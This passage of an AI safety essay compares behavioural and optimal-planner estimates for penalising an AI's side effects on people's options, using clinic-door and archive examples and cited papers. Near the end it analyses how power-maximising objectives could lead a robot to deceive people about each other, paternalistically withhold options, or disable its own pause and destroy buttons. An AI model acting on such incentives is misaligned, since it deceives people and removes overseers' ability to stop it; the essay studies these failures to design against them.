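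Taken literally, the criterion rules out too much. Locking the archive reduces a visitor's chance of getting there from 0.01 to 0, so both actions open to the AI in the building count as obstructive, and the criterion gives no basis for choosing between them. It would also prevent a robot from moving the flour to a better cupboard if doing so delayed one flatmate by a single step and saved the others ten. A tolerance of 0.02 would let the AI lock the archive and keep the main door open. But if the tolerance applied to each goal separately, many small losses could still add up.

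Non-obstruction also uses a different baseline from the stepwise penalties. It compares a world with the AI switched on to one with it switched off, whereas they compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Non-obstruction is therefore better suited to judging a whole system than to steering it step by step. It is also a tool for thinking about AI designs and includes no method for working out $\pi_g$.

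### Where the human model would come from

All of these proposals need a record or a prediction of what a person wants, what situation she is in, what she does there, and whether it works. Ordinary records rarely contain all four. A door sensor at the clinic counts the people who came in, but it doesn't record who turned back or why. The London travel card data left out people who stayed at home. The Arkansas survey came closer to covering all four, since nearly everyone with insurance wants to keep it, but it covered only one change to one programme.

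Heitzig and Potham restrict goals to sets of states, which they hope will make the list of goals easier to derive from what language models have learned about the world and about typical human aims. Deriving the list this way would require statistics about what people in general want, but no data on any particular bystander's aims. They acknowledge, however, that the way a designer divides up the goals can distort the score. If the list has a separate goal for each of fifty sandwiches and a single goal for seeing a doctor, closing the sandwich shop counts as a far greater loss of power than closing the surgery. An appendix to the 2026 paper proposes making every state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. The designer then has to decide how finely to divide the states, which raises much the same problem.

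The rationality parameter, $\beta$, is simple to estimate in principle. If people with a known goal choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0, and 88% choose the better one, $\beta$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2. But estimates from small samples are rough. With 100 observed choices, the 95% margin of error around 88% runs from about 82% to 94%, which puts $\beta$ between 1.5 and 2.8. At a $\zeta$ of 2, the best menu could have anywhere from three to sixteen options. This example also assumes that the goal and the values of the actions are known. Estimating $\beta$ is harder when the observer doesn't know the goal, because a person who ignores an option may be careless or may not want it.

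$\beta$ may also change with the situation. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham allow it to depend on the state, which gives the AI a reason to create conditions in which people decide well, such as a quieter room. They suggest estimating $\beta$ from observations and cite research that classifies mental workload from recordings of brain activity, but such recordings are unlikely to be available for people walking past a robot. For habits and social norms, they suggest using language models, which they think already understand norms. Estimating how many people will spot a keypad is very different from knowing that people drive on the right, though, and the exam-question results suggest that language models may be poor at such estimates.

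The same $\beta$ can also lead to more than one prediction. In the 2025 paper's equations, how carefully a person acts now depends on how much she expects to gain later, which depends on how carefully she will act then. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two states and two actions in which the same $\beta$ is consistent with up to three different levels of success. The AI would need another rule or more evidence to choose among them. The 2026 paper avoids the problem by taking the policy as given and assuming that no situation can recur.

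Some data would be easy to collect. For example, an AI that plans to close the main door for a month could first close it for a morning, while a staff member stands by to let people in and counts how many find the back entrance on their own. This measures the behavioural value after the change without a model of why people fail. It works only if somebody can undo the change and the morning's visitors resemble the month's other visitors.

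Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound from how often people who pursue a goal achieve it and how often it would come about by chance. They propose using this bound to monitor how much power a deployed system's users keep. For users who state their requests, a developer could estimate both rates from the system's logs. Bystanders make no requests to the AI and may not appear in its logs, so someone would have to observe or ask them separately.

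Errors in the human model are also likely to understate people's losses. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and so lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. If the AI's model predicts that 90% of visitors, rather than 10%, will find the code, the estimated loss from blocking the main door drops from 0.855 to 0.095, and the repair looks much easier to justify. A developer who selects models partly by how many repairs they get done will tend to choose ones that make this mistake. Heitzig and Potham call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately look for such failures. The testers would need their own counts of how many people get through the door.

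## When is it safer to assume an optimal planner?

A developer who has no observations of how people behave could assume an optimal planner instead. The developer can calculate the optimal value $V^*$ from a list of goals, a map of the building and a description of what people can physically do. This is possible even on the day a building opens, or for a fire exit that nobody has ever used.

Assuming an optimal planner also prevents an impatient developer from inflating people's estimated success rate, because the planner already does as well as anyone could. The assumption is cautious about an option the AI removes, since it gives people full credit for what they could have done before, but it is as optimistic as possible about the substitute that remains.

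### Behaviour doesn't show what people want

Records of behaviour have another weakness that more records can't fix. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into a policy. The paper proves that for any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy.

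Suppose a visitor uses the clinic's main door when it is open and goes home when it is shut. She may want to see a doctor but be unable to find the other entrance. She may plan perfectly and want to do exactly what she does, including going home. Or she may want nothing and act this way regardless. All three explanations predict every step she takes, so even an AI that can predict her perfectly can't tell from her behavior which one is true.

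Preferring the simplest account doesn't break the tie. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. The last two accounts are about as short as possible, since they add almost nothing to the policy itself. A realistic account has to specify her biases in detail, so it is probably longer. Reversing both halves of the realistic account, so that she wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible, gives an account of about the same length.

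This affects the planning gap, because the gap is the same quantity as the "regret" in their paper. The gap is zero everywhere in the last two accounts and may be large in the first, so behaviour alone can't show how large anybody's planning gap is.

A side-effect penalty can avoid most of this problem if the designer stipulates the goals, so that the AI doesn't have to discover what visitors want. The AI takes "being inside the clinic" as a goal and estimates how often people with that goal achieve it. If it can predict what they do at each door, it can calculate the behavioural loss with simple arithmetic. Competing explanations of why they do it don't change the result, because they all predict the same steps.

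The AI still has to know whose behaviour to count. Suppose 1,000 people walk past the blocked main door and 95 go in at the back. If all 1,000 came for the clinic, 9.5% succeeded, and the average loss is 0.855 per person. If only 100 did, 95% succeeded, the same as when the main door was open, so the loss is zero. A designer could settle this by counting only people with appointments and assuming they all want to get in. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, because observation can't establish it, but few people would dispute this one.

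The archive has no appointments, so somebody has to judge whether a person who turned back was lost or just curious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements vary. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, some people changed their minds about which answer to a choice problem was rational after hearing an argument for the other answer.

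Knowing people's goals also doesn't show how they will act in a building the AI has yet to alter. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn how simulated people plan, including some who noticed only nearby rewards and others who underestimated the risk of slipping. The researchers trained a neural network on tasks with known goals, then used it to infer the goals in other tasks. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so inaccurately that switching to it hurt the results far more than learning the biases helped.

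If the goals are stipulated, a penalty needs only the forward half of that method, which predicts behaviour from a goal and a layout, so the result may be too pessimistic for this purpose. But even the forward half works only if people plan the same way in similar environments. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. An optimal-planner estimate needs neither the labels nor this assumption, which is an advantage in places like the archive, where nobody knows who wanted what.

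### Options people can't use yet

Only 1% of the people who want the archive find it today, but next year somebody may put up a sign, or visitors may carry an assistant that can read building plans. The penalty for locking the route is almost zero if it is based on present behaviour. A penalty that assumes optimal planners is larger, so it helps keep the route open for people who will learn the way or get help.

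However, the optimal penalty is calculated as if the sign were certain to go up. Suppose that with probability $q$ a sign goes up straight away and everyone then finds the archive. The expected loss from locking the route is $0.01 + 0.99q$, which exceeds the 0.855 loss at the clinic only if $q$ is above about 0.85. An AI with a reasonable estimate of $q$ should use it. If nobody can estimate $q$, assuming an optimal planner is the cautious choice for the archive, though it still ignores the people at the clinic.

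The case for protecting rarely used options is stronger when the damage is permanent. Suppose the clinic's main door reopens after four weeks but the archive stays locked for good, and each place has one person a week who wants to visit. The clinic loses 3.42 visits in total. The archive loses only 0.01 visits a week, but its total overtakes the clinic's after 342 weeks (about six and a half years), even if nobody gets better at finding it. A behavioural penalty can therefore protect the archive too, if it gives enough weight to later losses. A weekly discount factor of 0.99 is too low, because the archive's discounted losses then never add up to more than 1 visit. At 0.999 they add up to 10.

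Relying on help from machines is also risky if the machine is the AI that closed the route, because a person who can reach the archive only by asking the robot loses access when the robot breaks down. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers make an AI assume a small chance, at every step, that it will stop working, so that it has a reason not to make people too dependent on it. An optimal-planner estimate needs the same correction if it counts the AI's own help. The estimate also protects only routes in the AI's model of the world, so it can't protect a passage that the map leaves out.

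### People whom the model expects to fail

A person's behavioural loss is never larger than her behavioural value before the action, because she can't lose more than she has. If a model predicts that a jobseeker will complete an online form 5% of the time, the behavioural penalty for removing the form is at most 0.05. The AI would count the loss to twenty people like her as equal to the loss to one person who always succeeds. With some teaching she might have learned to complete the form most of the time, but she can't learn once it has been removed. Her failure then seems to confirm the prediction. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the general problem that an AI's predictions can influence what they predict.

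Assuming an ideal planner avoids this, but it can fail the same woman in another way. Suppose she succeeds 95% of the time at a staffed counter. If the AI closes the counter and leaves the form, her optimal loss is zero, because an ideal planner fills in the form correctly, but her behavioural loss is 0.9. The optimal penalty therefore lets the AI remove the counter she depends on, while protecting the form, which she can hardly use.

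Giving extra weight to people with little power doesn't solve the problem. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, $\xi$ sets this weight. When $\xi$ is 3, no gain to seven people who have one binary choice each can make up for taking away another person's only binary choice. But a 5% chance is worth far less than a binary choice in their metric. Suppose two people can each stay at home or use a route of their own, one with a 95% chance of success and the other with a 5% chance, and the robot has to close one route. If $\zeta$, the exponent that favours reliable goals, is 2, closing the first person's route removes 0.93 bits of power and closing the second's removes 0.004. The robot therefore closes the second person's route at every value of $\xi$.

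Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer two other tools. The first gives each person a separate caring coefficient. A coefficient 19 times as large would make the two losses equal, but somebody has to choose it, and it would also multiply any error in the 5% estimate by 19. The second scores the AI by the outcome for whoever ends up worst off. That gives a tie in this example, because somebody is left with a chance of zero whichever route the robot closes.

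A designer could instead penalize the AI for the fraction of each person's chances that is lost. A fall from 5% to zero would then count as a complete loss, but so would the fall from 1% to zero at the archive. The clinic's visitors would lose only 90% of their chances, so the AI would block the clinic.

### Habits and better arrangements

A penalty based on present behaviour can also keep things as they are for no good reason. When the robot moved the flour closer to the flatmate, her behavioural value fell from 0.59 to 0.48, so a penalty based only on her next visit penalises the move. But if she remembers the new place from the second visit on and then takes one step, her average value over ten visits is 0.86, well above the original 0.59. Her habit isn't worth protecting in this case, and some of the London commuters whose stations closed during the strike found the same about their usual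 routes.

This is mainly an objection to assuming that people never learn. A behavioural estimate that includes learning lets the robot move the flour but limits how often. If the robot moved the flour to a new, equally close cupboard every day, the flatmate would never learn where to find it, but her optimal value would stay the same. A penalty based on optimal value therefore gives the robot no reason to leave things where people expect them.

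### Protecting people from their own mistakes

An AI that models people's mistakes may paternalistically restrict what people can do, for their own good. Heitzig and Potham's robot, which maximises modelled human power, has several incentives of this kind besides shortening menus. Some of them are removed by a penalty that counts only reductions in each person's chance of reaching each goal, compared with what that chance would be if the AI did nothing.

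The clearest example in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper is a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. She has 100 effective goals while awake and one in a coma. Having the pill slightly increases her power because it gives her one more option. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot lets her have the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million. Most people would approve of this caution with a coma pill, but the same reasoning could lead a robot to withhold a ladder or a bottle of wine, though with a less extreme threshold.

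Part of this incentive remains under the loss-only penalty. The robot still has a reason to refuse to hand over the pill, because she may take it by mistake, which lowers her chance of reaching every other goal. It no longer has a reason to take away a pill she already owns, because that removes an option and the penalty ignores the gain in safety. With optimal values, the robot also has no reason to refuse her the pill, since an ideal planner takes it only if she wants to be in a coma.

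The second incentive is to give people false expectations of one another. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching her goal. If only one does, she has a 1/3 chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. Each person does better by cooperating if the other won't, so the robot makes each falsely believe that the other won't. Both then cooperate. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this deception is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases total power. But they suggest an extra penalty for the difference between what people expect of each other and what they will do.

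A loss-only penalty gives the robot no credit for creating these false beliefs, but it can discourage the robot from correcting them. If the robot tells one person that the other will cooperate, she stops cooperating and is certain to succeed, while the other person's chance falls from 3/4 to 1/3. The penalty includes that fall but not the gain. The robot could also use a falsehood to cancel out a loss it caused elsewhere in its task. If the penalty uses optimal values, the robot has neither incentive, because an ideal planner already knows what the other person will do. But for the same reason, the penalty wouldn't stop the robot from lying to people for some other purpose.

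The third incentive is for the robot to disable its own off switches. Suppose a person has 100 effective goals with the robot's help, and at each step while the buttons work, there is a 1% chance that she will pause the robot and a 1% chance that she will destroy it. By the 2025 paper's calculation, the robot disables the destroy button no matter how many effective goals she would have without its help. It disables the pause button as well only if she would have about one. If the chance that she destroys it is 0.1% instead, the robot leaves both buttons on as long as she would have at least 92 effective goals without its help.

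Under a penalty that compares the robot's action with doing nothing, goal by goal, the robot has a reason to leave both buttons alone. Disabling one takes away something she could do, and leaving it on incurs no penalty, even if she later presses it. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes a different rule against losses, under which total human power must not fall below its present level in the long run. If the destroy button is on, leaving it on breaks this rule because she may press it and lose the robot's help for good, but disabling it also breaks the rule because she loses the ability to press it. Heitzig and Potham warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy. If the robot then chooses whichever action breaks the rule least, it is again maximising long-term power, and it disables the button.

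### Combining the two losses

Since each estimate catches harm that the other misses, a designer might combine them. One way is to charge whichever loss is larger. In the earlier example, action A, which blocks the clinic's main door, would cost 0.855, and action B, which locks the archive, would cost 1. The AI would still choose A. Another way is to give the behavioural loss a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

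$$w\,L^{\pi} + (1-w)\,L^*$$

A's loss is then $0.855w$, and B's is $0.01w + (1-w)$, or $1 - 0.99w$. B's loss is lower only if $w$ is above $1/1.845$, or about 0.54.

| Charge | A | A with the door code posted | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Behavioural loss | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.01 |
| Larger of the two | 0.855 | 0.095 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.5$ | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.6$ | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

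Both combinations give the AI a reason to post the code. If the AI can post it, penalizing the AI for the larger loss works better than the choice of A suggests, because the clinic would turn away 95 visitors in a thousand instead of 855. Locking the archive would still have reduced that number to only 10. The weight would have to exceed 0.92 for the weighted sum to favour B over A with the code posted.

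The weight $w$ can be based on how long people need to learn, since choosing it to get the preferred answer in one example would be arbitrary. Suppose a closure lasts $H$ weeks, and people behave as they do now for the first $T$ weeks and like ideal planners afterwards. Their average loss is then the weighted sum with $w = T/H$. For a ten-week repair, locking the archive does less harm if people take more than about 5.4 weeks to learn.

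That assumes everyone eventually learns the door code. In the more detailed version of the example, 60 of every 100 visitors cannot get the code, so the clinic's loss never falls below 0.57. In that case, B does less harm if learning takes more than about 3.4 weeks. A patient who visits only once never gets past the first week, so for her $w$ is 1.

People may also learn one route much faster than another, and then a single weight gives the wrong answer. If the clinic's visitors learn within a tenth of the repair period and nobody learns the way to the archive, blocking the clinic (A) causes a loss of 0.086 and locking the archive (B) causes a loss of 0.01, so the AI should lock the archive. With a weight of 0.1 for both, it would block the clinic. That would be right only if people learned the way to the archive just as quickly, because locking it would then cause a loss of 0.90.
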